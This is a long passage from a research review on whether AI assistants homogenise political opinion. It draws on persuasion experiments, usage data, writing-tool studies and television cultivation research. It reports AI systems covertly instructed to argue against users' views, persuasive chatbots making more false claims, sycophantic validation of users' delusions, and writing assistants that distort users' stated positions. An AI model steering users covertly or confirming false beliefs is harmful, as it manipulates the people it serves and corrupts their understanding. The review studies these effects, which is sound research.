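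*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports a similar improvement in feelings. Participants spent five minutes learning about the immigration views of a typical political opponent, played by a chatbot, while the comparison group debated cats and dogs.

Agreement can therefore make opposed groups like each other more without reducing their disagreement. Integration propaganda would make their beliefs more alike, so this kind of closeness does not support the comparison. These experiments also ensured that a political conversation took place, whereas in everyday use someone has to bring politics up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that this difference matters considerably.

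## How far does an assistant move political views in everyday use?

An assistant probably moves political views very little in everyday use, mainly because people seldom talk to it about politics. The same models are highly persuasive when researchers instruct them to argue and pay people to listen. In a field experiment that tested both situations, a chatbot that quietly argued against its users for eight weeks shifted their opinions about a tenth as much as a single open argument did.

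### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with 19 language models. In each conversation, the researchers told the model to argue for a position on one of 707 issues. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model for about nine minutes, and a comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The study appeared in *Science* in December 2025, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025).

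Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than models that told stories or appealed to people's moral values. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across the whole experiment.

The chatbots were also less accurate when they made more claims. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A chatbot that lists 25 facts in nine minutes may leave people with only a general impression, like the technical advertisement in Ellul's example.

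Personalisation increased the effect only slightly. Some models received the person's starting opinion and reasons, and others had extra training on people's politics and demographics. On average, this added 0.43 points to the effect, or about 5 percent. In the earlier model of writing style, an assistant that learned half from its own user left people more alike than an impersonal one only if personalisation raised its influence by more than a third, which is far more than 5 percent. But these models were tailoring arguments to strangers, so the result doesn't settle how much trust an assistant can earn by agreeing with someone for months.

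Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that chatbots moved opinions by about 13 points on the same 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for members of the public. The debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The chatbots' advantage came mostly from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed a chatbot to human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI.

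### How long the effect lasts

Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, 2,782 people rated the same positions again 5 to 10 months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Ellul thought integration propaganda had to be permanent, and these figures suggest why it might need to be, but they don't show how much repetition would achieve. If 40 percent of an effect survived each month, and someone had the same conversation monthly, the total would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. But if the last 1.9 points never faded, and each conversation added another 1.9, a year of monthly conversations would add more than 20 points. The truth probably lies between these extremes,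 since an argument is probably less effective the twelfth time someone hears it.

### Opinions and actions

Changing what people do is a separate matter from changing what they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to open another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

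The versions that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. In the second experiment, presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already did.

This is close to what Ellul said about newspaper readers, who start with a vague leaning and end up ready to act on it. An assistant that took its users' side might change their behaviour without changing their opinions, and a survey of opinions would miss the change. But these chatbots asked users to sign a petition, which takes very little effort and which ordinary assistants rarely ask for.

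### Eight weeks of quiet argument

All of these studies were designed so that a persuasive conversation would happen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, tests persuasion without that guarantee. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and image features and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already had an AI assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences.

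Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the platform, completing small paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Velez and his co-authors then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everybody. The assistant could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. Another 1,106 people had an unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 did too, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

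The researchers chose UBI to give the quiet assistant a good chance of changing views. Few Americans have fixed opinions about UBI, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. The researchers expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, only 60 percent had encountered UBI, and the assistant had mentioned it in 3.4 percent of conversations.

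| | Eight weeks of quiet argument | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming UBI | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

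The effect of quiet argument is only just distinguishable from zero, and the weekly surveys showed no sign that it grew over time.

Low exposure explains part of the difference. The average shift in a group is the share of people reached times their average shift. The assistant argued its assigned side at least once with about 51 percent of those who completed the final survey, so the people it reached moved by about 0.068 SD, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of an open argument. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for UBI heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but they moved no further.

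The comparison also depends on timing, because the researchers measured the open argument's effect immediately, whereas many people in the quiet group had last heard about UBI weeks earlier. If the open argument's effect faded as quickly as the effects in the 2025 study, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 within a month, which is roughly twice the effect on the people whom quiet argument reached. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later that would have tested this, but they cancelled it because the first effect was so small. The tenfold difference in average effect is therefore a fair comparison of what the two methods achieved by the end of the study, but it probably exaggerates the long-run difference.

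### Did the two sides draw together?

The experiment also tests convergence, because the assistant argued against UBI with supporters and for it with opponents. Opponents moved 0.057 SD toward UBI and supporters moved 0.022 SD away, which brought the two sides about 0.08 SD closer together. After one open argument, opponents moved 0.22 SD and supporters 0.42 SD, which brought them 0.64 SD closer.

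A change of 0.08 SD hardly affects disagreement in the population. If everyone on a side moved by the same amount, the overall spread of opinion would fall by at most about 4 percent, however far apart the sides started. The figure is rough because the separate estimates for supporters and opponents rely on smaller groups and weren't part of the registered plan.

This is smaller than the convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found in decision tasks, and it came from an assistant that challenged its users instead of flattering them. Unlike an assistant with a fixed default, this one did not steer everyone toward a common position, so if it had been far more effective, supporters and opponents could have swapped sides.

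The assistant unintentionally argued more gently against UBI than for it. When arguing against UBI, it often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubts, whereas it usually began with its arguments when making the case for UBI. The gentler approach resembles that of an assistant that sympathises with users and then gives them its default answer. It had less effect here, but the people who received it also heard fewer arguments, so we can't tell whether the gentler approach caused the difference.

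The small model of repeated advice included 50 consultations on one question. People in the quiet group averaged 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. At that rate, 50 such conversations would take about six years.

### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers probably made persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary life by paying people to hold at least ten conversations a week and choosing an issue on which opinions are weak. But other features of the experiment made persuasion harder. The instructions were restrained, nobody had trained the models to persuade, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive information. Users also rated the modified assistant as slightly more biased than the unmodified one, which suggests that covert steering may not stay completely hidden.

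An earlier test on the same platform suggests that an assistant moves views much more when the subject comes up. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. It had instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, five times the later effect for UBI. About 0.10 SD remained three weeks later, and after nine weeks the difference was no longer significant.

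In this test, unlike in the main experiment, everyone who heard the one-sided case was pushed in the same direction. That is closer to how Ellul thought a society's influences work, but pushing everyone equally would not reduce disagreement.

Four weeks may also be too short for people to come to trust an assistant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied how attitudes to a chatbot change with use. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

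Repeated use mattered more than personalisation. As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice, whichever version they had. Personalisation made no significant difference to closeness or perceived competence. On the first day it made people less receptive to advice, including from the version with memory, which had nothing to remember yet, so the instruction to personalise was probably responsible. Jain and colleagues suspected the same cause in their study of sycophancy.

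The study is useful mainly because it separates familiarity from personalisation, which usually increase together. It has two weaknesses as evidence about political influence. Everyone had five sessions, so there was no group with fewer to show whether the chatbot caused the daily increases or people just got used to answering the same questions. And Akbulut and colleagues measured feelings about the chatbot and its advice on relationships, not opinions about society.

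In the UBI experiment, the views of people who already trusted the platform moved 0.060 SD and those of the others moved 0.021 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Familiarity may make an assistant more influential, but so far there is much better evidence that it makes people welcome the assistant more.

### How often does politics come up?

Estimates of how much people discuss politics with assistants range from about half a percent to 10 percent of conversations, largely because researchers count different things. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* has the broadest data, with 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 American adults shared over a year. It counts anything involving politics, government or law. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* uses data from Anthropic and counts only conversations whose main topic is politics. Politics ranked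 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day, when interest was presumably near its peak.

| Source | Conversations | What counts as political | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers University | ChatGPT, July 2025 to June 2026 | Politics, government or law | 7.8% |
| Rutgers University | The same | Public debate only | About 3.4% |
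| *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* | Claude, April and May 2026 | Politics as the main topic | About 0.5% |
| Anthropic figures in Velez and colleagues | Claude, late September 2026 | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| The same | The same | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Anthropic | Claude, Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
| Anthropic | The same | Elections or voting | More than 5% |

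Conversations about elections were about ten times as common on Election Day as six weeks earlier. In the spring, the share of political conversations rose by about 20 percent in states that held May primaries, compared with other states.

Few people use assistants for election news. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent of American adults had done so. The figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people in mid-October, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). If a chatbot argued openly with everyone in that 8 percent and moved each person by 0.36 SD, as in the UBI experiment, the average opinion among all adults would shift by only 0.03 SD.

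That calculation covers one election and one narrow use. Over a year, 47 percent of the people in the Rutgers study had at least one conversation involving politics, government or law, so a weak influence could reach many more people than were counted in the election figures.

People who raise politics with assistants most often are probably also the hardest to persuade, since Velez and colleagues point out that they tend to be politically engaged and have settled opinions. Low-profile contests are an exception. Anthropic found that most people asked Claude for information, such as a candidate's positions, but were much more likely to ask for help deciding when the question was about a judge or a ballot measure. Voters often know almost nothing about these contests, so a modest slant in an assistant's default answer could matter more there than in a presidential race.

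Users rarely question what an assistant tells them about politics. In the Rutgers data, only 19 percent of political conversations contained any reaction to ChatGPT's answers. Users asked for evidence in 0.22 percent and brought in an outside source in 0.36 percent. When they disputed an answer, they usually asserted a view they already held. Since users don't push back in most of these conversations, an assistant's tendency to give in under pressure can affect only a minority of them.

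### Assumptions that need no opening

The UBI assistant had to wait for a suitable moment because it was promoting a particular policy. Integration propaganda would work more through assumptions that an assistant could convey in almost any conversation without changing the subject, such as that a person who loses a job should retrain, or that existing rules are the natural starting point. On the experimental platform, everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5 percent of conversations, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion.

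The Rutgers figures also support this. About 53 percent of the political conversations concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, documents or legal situation, and 43 percent concerned society at large. Someone who asks how to claim a benefit usually gets an answer that takes the benefit system for granted. That is what they need, but such answers may also be the most common way assistants convey a picture of how society works. The UBI experiment measured opinions about only one proposal, so it can't show whether many such answers have any effect.

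The social media test gives slight evidence that beliefs about what experts agree on can stay changed for longer than people's own opinions. Participants' views on whether social media does more good than harm had returned almost to normal within weeks. But those who had heard the one-sided case remained less likely to believe that scientists consider social media harmful. That difference was still about 0.1 SD after eight weeks, though it was smaller and no longer significant a week later. People can easily repeat a belief about expert agreement in later arguments without remembering where they got it.

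## Are people's ideas and words becoming more alike outside the laboratory?

People's writing has become somewhat more alike since ChatGPT appeared, and scientists who use language models seem to propose less distinctive projects. There is no good evidence yet that people's beliefs have also converged. Real-world studies mostly measure wording and subject matter, while the clearest evidence about opinions comes from experiments with writing tools that researchers deliberately slanted.

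### Wording

Words that language models overuse have become more common in many languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) tracked the 20 words most typical of AI text in each language, comparing news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. These words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8, with an average rise of 15.1 percent. A matched set of ordinary words became 4.5 percent less common.

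This could happen even if no journalist picked up a new word, because a newspaper that has a chatbot draft its articles will print the chatbot's vocabulary. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) avoids this problem by studying unscripted speech. It tracks 34 formal words, such as "delve", in conversational podcasts from before and after 2022. It also tracks synonyms such as "explore" and "investigate", because a rise in all of them would only mean that people were talking about research more often.

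In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether writers differ less from one another, which counts of single words don't show. They scored the complexity of about 778,000 texts (stories on Reddit, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers) and calculated the variance of the scores each month. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, falls when the texts become more alike in complexity.

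After ChatGPT's release, variance began to fall or fell faster in all three collections. Among the abstracts, it was already falling before the release and then fell nearly three times as fast. Only the local news showed an immediate drop. The researchers also tested whether months with more AI-written text preceded months with less variety, and found that they did for the abstracts and the stories but not for the news. The result for the stories is fragile because the test estimated about 40 coefficients from little more than 60 months of data.

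An experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories written before ChatGPT's release and asked three models to rephrase them or correct their grammar.

| Model and task | Change in variance, abstracts | Change in variance, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, correct grammar | −18% | −24% |
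| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, correct grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, correct grammar | +23% (disputable) | −24% |

Most rewriting made the texts more alike, though Llama 3's grammar corrections seem to have made the abstracts more varied. That increase was reliable in only one of the study's two tests. A 25 percent fall in variance is a fall of only about 13 percent in the standard deviation.

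The same study shows why similar wording need not mean similar belief. The researchers trained programs to guess authors' political affiliation from texts from the US Congress, then had language models rewrite the texts. The programs' average score fell from 0.66 to 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.49, so rewriting removed about two fifths of their advantage over guessing. The programs also labeled more Republicans as Democrats after the rewriting. The authors' politics had not changed, because a model had only edited their words.

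People's beliefs can also become more alike while their wording stays different. If five people come to agree about a tax but each explains it in their own way, a study of style would find no change.

### Ideas

Evidence about people's ideas bears more directly on their beliefs than evidence about their wording does, but it is hard to separate an idea from the way someone presents it. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) combined confidential grant proposals with the full record of awards from two American funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Proposals with signs of AI use tended to differ less from recently funded work. They were also more likely to win funding at the NIH, but AI use made no apparent difference to funding at the NSF.

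The study suggests that AI may so far have changed how scientists present their ideas and fit them to prevailing norms more than how they do research. If so, some of the lost distinctiveness is again in the wording, because two scientists can describe different projects in the same familiar terms. Scientists who use AI may also have been more conventional before they started using it. But the NIH result suggests that scientists could conform without being persuaded. If conventional proposals win more money, scientists have a reason to write them regardless of what they privately think is worth studying.

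Reviews of this research sometimes conclude too quickly from similar outputs that people think alike. Ghosh and colleagues, for instance, write that chatbots' uniform answers have homogenising effects on users' beliefs and opinions. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) more usefully treat language, perspective and reasoning separately, but much of their evidence on perspective concerns the models rather than the people who use them. They argue that a model affects which ideas come to users' minds by offering millions of people the same completions. That is plausible, but it needs evidence from users.

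### Did new versions of GPT narrow what people talked about?

Qiu and colleagues, whose theorem described how a loop between an AI and its users could lock in a false belief, looked for signs of that loop in real conversations. They used WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The conversations took place over a year on a website that offered both models.

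A language model listed about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and a clustering program arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broader and broader clusters toward the root. The main analysis used only the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

To measure diversity, the researchers considered pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest cluster containing both. "Abortion" and "contraception" might share a small cluster, while "abortion" and "volcano" might share only the whole tree. The score is

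diversity = 1 − log(average of [size of tree / size of shared cluster]) / log(size of tree).

It is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if every pair shared a cluster of 1,000.

Repetition strongly affects this score. If a tenth of all mentions were of a single concept and everything else was unrelated, only one pair in a hundred would be identical, but the score would fall from 1 to about 0.33. A modest number of people asking about the same thing could therefore look like a large loss of diversity.

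On the main measure, diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect people learning to use the models for more purposes.

They then looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. They fitted one curve to the trend before each switch and another after it, because most other influences should change smoothly and wouldn't bend the trend on that particular day. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches. Other measures mostly agreed for two of the switches but were mixed for the last GPT-3.5 update. The paper's summary refers to sudden drops in diversity, but this method tests for a change in the trend's slope.

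The causal explanation is that each new version had learned from more recent human data, and so returned users' own ideas to them more strongly. But a change in who used the website, or what they used it for, could produce the same pattern. For example, Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, because software was probably sending them. The diversity of all concepts in GPT-3.5 conversations fell over the year when these conversations were included but rose when they were removed, so the fall probably came from automated traffic rather than a change in people's beliefs.

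The researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users individually to account for changes in who was using the site, and controlled for language, time and other factors. They estimated that version updates reduced diversity on all six measures, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07). The six measures also overlap, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among six separate studies would be.

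Tracking individual users doesn't rule out a change in what they used the models for. A programmer who finds that a new version writes better code may stop asking it about religion. A new version also gives different replies, which can change what users write next. Either effect could begin on the day of the switch, so both explain a sudden bend in the trend more naturally than a gradual change in people's beliefs would.

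Even a perfect causal estimate would measure changes in the subjects people discuss, not in their opinions. If an opponent and a supporter of abortion both mentioned abortion, religion and law, this measure would treat their ideas as identical. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early-stage and are not certain why diversity fell. Their analysis gives a reason to run a randomised experiment, but little evidence that users came to agree.

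### What people write and what they think

An AI writing tool can misrepresent its user's opinion without changing what the user thinks. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's notes, full paragraph or rating of the proposal. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their view, but they edited it only 23 percent of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better.

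Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. The AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and 4.5 points more extreme. Writers also seemed more alike on 22 of 29 characteristics. For example, the standard deviation of apparent confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5, because AI changed the hesitant writers most.

So a reader of these paragraphs would see a population with more uniform manners and stronger political opinions than it really has. A researcher might call this homogenization or polarization, depending on whether they measured only the similarity of the texts or only the apparent opinions. The writers had given their ratings before the AI wrote anything, so neither result shows a change in what they believed.

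The misrepresentation could still affect other people's beliefs. In another test with 8,798 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive when the AI had distorted them more. Warning writers about the distortion did not make them edit more, and instructing the model to preserve their position did not significantly reduce the distortion.

Other experiments show that writing with a slanted tool can change the writer's own opinion. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early one by Maurice Jakesch, in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

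The current evidence comes from two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). Dolan (2026) gives the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote without help, some read a list of arguments for testing before they began, and some got AI suggestions favouring testing as they typed, which they could accept by pressing a key. The suggestions moved people's views nearly half a point toward favouring testing on a five-point scale, more than the list did.

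In the other experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks beforehand, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, people with the slanted tool shifted toward its position, while those without it didn't. Warning users about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who received suggestions found them reasonable and balanced.

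A half-point shift is about as large as the effect of one open argument in the universal basic income experiment, and about ten times the effect of eight weeks of quiet argument there. As with the open argument, people had to engage with the subject and gave their opinions right afterwards. Nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks.

It is also unclear why the suggestions change people's views. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, but that can't be the whole explanation, because views also shifted among the 30 percent or so who accepted no suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with an opinionated tool stopped searching their memories for ideas and began evaluating and elaborating on the tool's. This could also explain the shift, because even a writer who rejects a suggestion has spent time on the tool's argument instead of one of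 their own.

These experiments come closest to connecting wording with belief, but they show that people can adopt an assistant's slant, not that ordinary tools make people agree. To test that, researchers could randomly give some people an ordinary writing assistant for several months, then ask everyone for their opinions privately, with no AI involved. If assistants make beliefs more alike, the opinions of people who had one should become less varied and stay that way after they stop using it. The people whose arguments changed most should also change their opinions most. If only their writing style converged, their private answers would stay as varied as before.

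### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of changed beliefs in ordinary use. They took 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's assistant, and had language models classify them for "disempowerment". They use the term for conversations that leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their values.

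About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 2,100 (0.048 percent) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. At the second rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 that showed such signs.

Both rates are uncertain. Many people who adopt a false belief won't reveal it in the same conversation, so the true number could be higher. It could also be lower, because even a small error rate can distort the count of something so rare. If the classifiers wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, false alarms would make up about two fifths of the cases counted as adopted beliefs. In the researchers' checks, the main classifier came within one level of the human rating over 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four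 levels.

The most common cause of potential distortion was sycophantic validation, and outright invention was rare. Typically, a user sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built a larger claim on it. In some conversations, people came to see technical glitches and chance meetings as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, while in others people became convinced they were prophets.

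In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They gave ratings well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and shown signs of regret. Some had used Claude's words without sharing the thought behind them. They had sent romantic or family messages that Claude had drafted, then said things like "it wasn't me".

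Potentially harmful conversations became more common in the rated sample during 2025, especially around June. As with WildChat, the cause could be a change in the users. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.

These cases are good evidence of entrenchment in a small share of conversations, but not of conformity. Someone who becomes certain of being a prophet has moved away from what most people believe and from what other users believe.

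Claude's moral judgments are a more likely source of common content. In conversations about relationships, it often took the user's side and described the absent partner as "toxic", "narcissistic" or "gaslighting". Many users heard these same few terms applied to different people. If they learn to sort their partners and relatives into these categories, their ideas about what a bad relationship is might become more alike. Sharma and colleagues did not measure whether users later applied the labels elsewhere, and they detected no case in which Claude's judgment had clearly displaced a user's own values.

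## What measurements could detect a quiet loss of disagreement?

Researchers could now detect a fairly small loss of disagreement by tracking how much people's opinions vary on many issues, over months, in large groups that differ only in their use of assistants. Ellul thought no measurement could detect such a loss, and some of his objections still hold. In an appendix on whether propaganda works, he argued that surveys and experiments miss slow, pervasive influence, and that broad observation of a society is a better guide than figures.

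Ellul's main objection was that researchers "cannot find a 'zero' point". Everyone has been exposed to propaganda before a study begins, including the control group, so he concluded that a difference between the groups means nothing. He also scorned the American experiments of his time, in which students saw a few pamphlets or films and researchers then checked whether their prejudices had changed. He objected that the experimenter picked the question, the influence lasted only days or weeks, and the students were cut off from their normal surroundings.

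Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose schools and advertising have already reduced the standard deviation (SD) of opinion on some question from 3.0 to 2.0. If researchers then randomly give half of the people an assistant, and the SD falls to 1.9 in that half but stays at 2.0 in the other, the earlier propaganda can't explain the difference, because both halves went through it. The trial would measure what the assistant adds but not the earlier fall from 3.0 to 2.0, so Ellul was right that experiments can't measure the total effect of everything a society teaches.

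His complaint about short, artificial experiments still applies, since much of the evidence on assistants comes from a single conversation on a subject the researchers chose. He also thought that surveys work badly in calm periods, because the questions must be precise and people can't report beliefs they don't know they hold, and that surveys don't measure how strongly people hold their views. In 1948, he wrote, it meant nothing to say that 25 percent of the French were Communists and 25 percent anti-Communists, because the Communists included organised militants ready for sacrifice, while the anti-Communists were passive individuals.

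At one point, though, Ellul made his theory impossible to test. After the Second World War, British and American researchers interviewed German prisoners and mostly found that propaganda had had no decisive effect. Ellul reasonably doubted what prisoners told their captors. But he added that the more these studies showed no effect, the more they proved that the men were still living as propaganda had taught them. If a finding of no effect counts as proof of an effect, no result can count against the theory. Researchers therefore need to say beforehand which results would count against the idea.

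### What television researchers found

George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, faced a similar problem with television, which reached nearly everyone. In *Violence Profile No. 11*, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) argued that no unexposed control group existed, and that an experiment looking for change could miss television's effect because it might work by keeping beliefs stable. They therefore compared light viewers, who in most of their surveys watched under two hours a day, with heavy viewers, who watched over four.

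They found that groups that differed among light television viewers were more alike among heavy viewers, a pattern they called mainstreaming. One question asked people whether their chance of being involved in violence in any given week was about one in ten or one in a hundred. One in ten is closer to television drama, where 64 percent of major characters were involved in violence. Among people with low incomes, 84 percent of both light and heavy viewers chose that answer. Among people with higher incomes, 62 percent of light viewers chose it, a gap of 22 points, but heavy viewers chose it almost as often as poorer people did.

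Part of that could be a ceiling effect, since a group already at 84 percent has little room to rise. Their results on mistrust are harder to explain that way. Non-white Americans were more mistrustful than white Americans on average, but heavy viewing went with less mistrust among non-white people and more among white people, which narrowed the gap. *Television and the Cultivation of Authoritarianism* (Morgan and Shanahan, 2017) reports that a 1982 study by Gerbner's team found a similar pattern in politics, where liberals and conservatives who watched a lot of television held more similar views on issues such as abortion.

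After Gerbner and colleagues controlled for education, income, sex, race, age and newspaper reading, television viewing had a correlation of only 0.11 with a set of beliefs about violence, so it explained about 1 percent of the variation between people. Later television research has found correlations of about the same size. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) combined 66 samples and found an average correlation of 0.123 for social media. The correlation was lower when researchers measured active use, and talking to an assistant is among the most active kinds of media use. These correlations measure how the average belief changes with exposure, but not how much disagreement is left.

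Heavy viewers also differ from light viewers in many ways besides how much television they watch. Gerbner and colleagues accepted that an overall link between viewing and feelings of alienation seemed to disappear when another researcher controlled for several characteristics at once. In a 2016 survey of 1,053 Americans, Morgan and Shanahan found that heavy viewers held more authoritarian values, but they acknowledged that data from one moment can't show whether the viewing or the values came first.

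Exposure was hard to measure. Potter (1994) reviewed this literature in *Cultivation Theory and Research* and found that researchers had always relied on people's own reports of their viewing and had rarely questioned the same people twice. They also used different cutoffs for light and heavy viewing, so someone who watched for three hours a day was a heavy viewer in one study and a medium viewer in others. Two researchers who compared viewing diaries with people's ratings of how often they watched found poor agreement.

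Gerbner and colleagues also described "resonance", in which television has more effect on people whose own lives resemble what they see on it. For example, residents of large cities were already more afraid to walk alone at night, and heavy viewing went with a larger increase in fear among them than among other people. Because mainstreaming brings groups together and resonance can push them apart, anyone who has already seen the results can explain either outcome, a problem that better data would not have solved. Researchers studying assistants should therefore name in advance the questions on which they expect people to converge.

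### Measuring disagreement among eight people

Suppose eight people rate a proposed tax from 0 to 10. Four of them use assistant A, whose default position is 3, and four use assistant B, whose default is 7. Over a year, everyone moves halfway toward the default of their own assistant. (This is far more than any study would lead us to expect, but it keeps the numbers whole.)

| | Users of assistant A | Users of assistant B |
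|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 7, 9 |
| After a year | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 7, 8 |

The average of all eight is 5 both times. Other measures show that a good deal has happened.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of all eight | 3.16 | 1.87 |
| Gap between people who began as opponents (1 or 3) and as supporters (7 or 9) | 6 | 3 |
| Average difference between two people, over all 28 pairs | 4.0 | 2.4 |
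| Average distance from the default of one's own assistant | 3 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation among users of the same assistant | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| Gap between the averages of A's users and B's users | 0 | 2 |

The last two rows split the total spread into differences among users of the same assistant and differences between the two sets of users. The variance (the SD squared) was 10 before, all of it among users of the same assistant. Afterwards it was 3.5, with 2.5 among users of the same assistant and 1 between the two sets. The population became more alike overall but developed a new division unrelated to its old one. A study that followed only one company's users would have missed the new division and overstated the convergence.

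When researchers sort people into opponents and supporters by their first answers, the gap between the two groups tends to narrow the second time they ask, even if nobody has changed their mind. Some people who first say 9 would normally say 8 but were in an unusual mood that day, so they will probably give a milder answer next time. Researchers therefore need to compare the change in the gap with the change in a comparison group.

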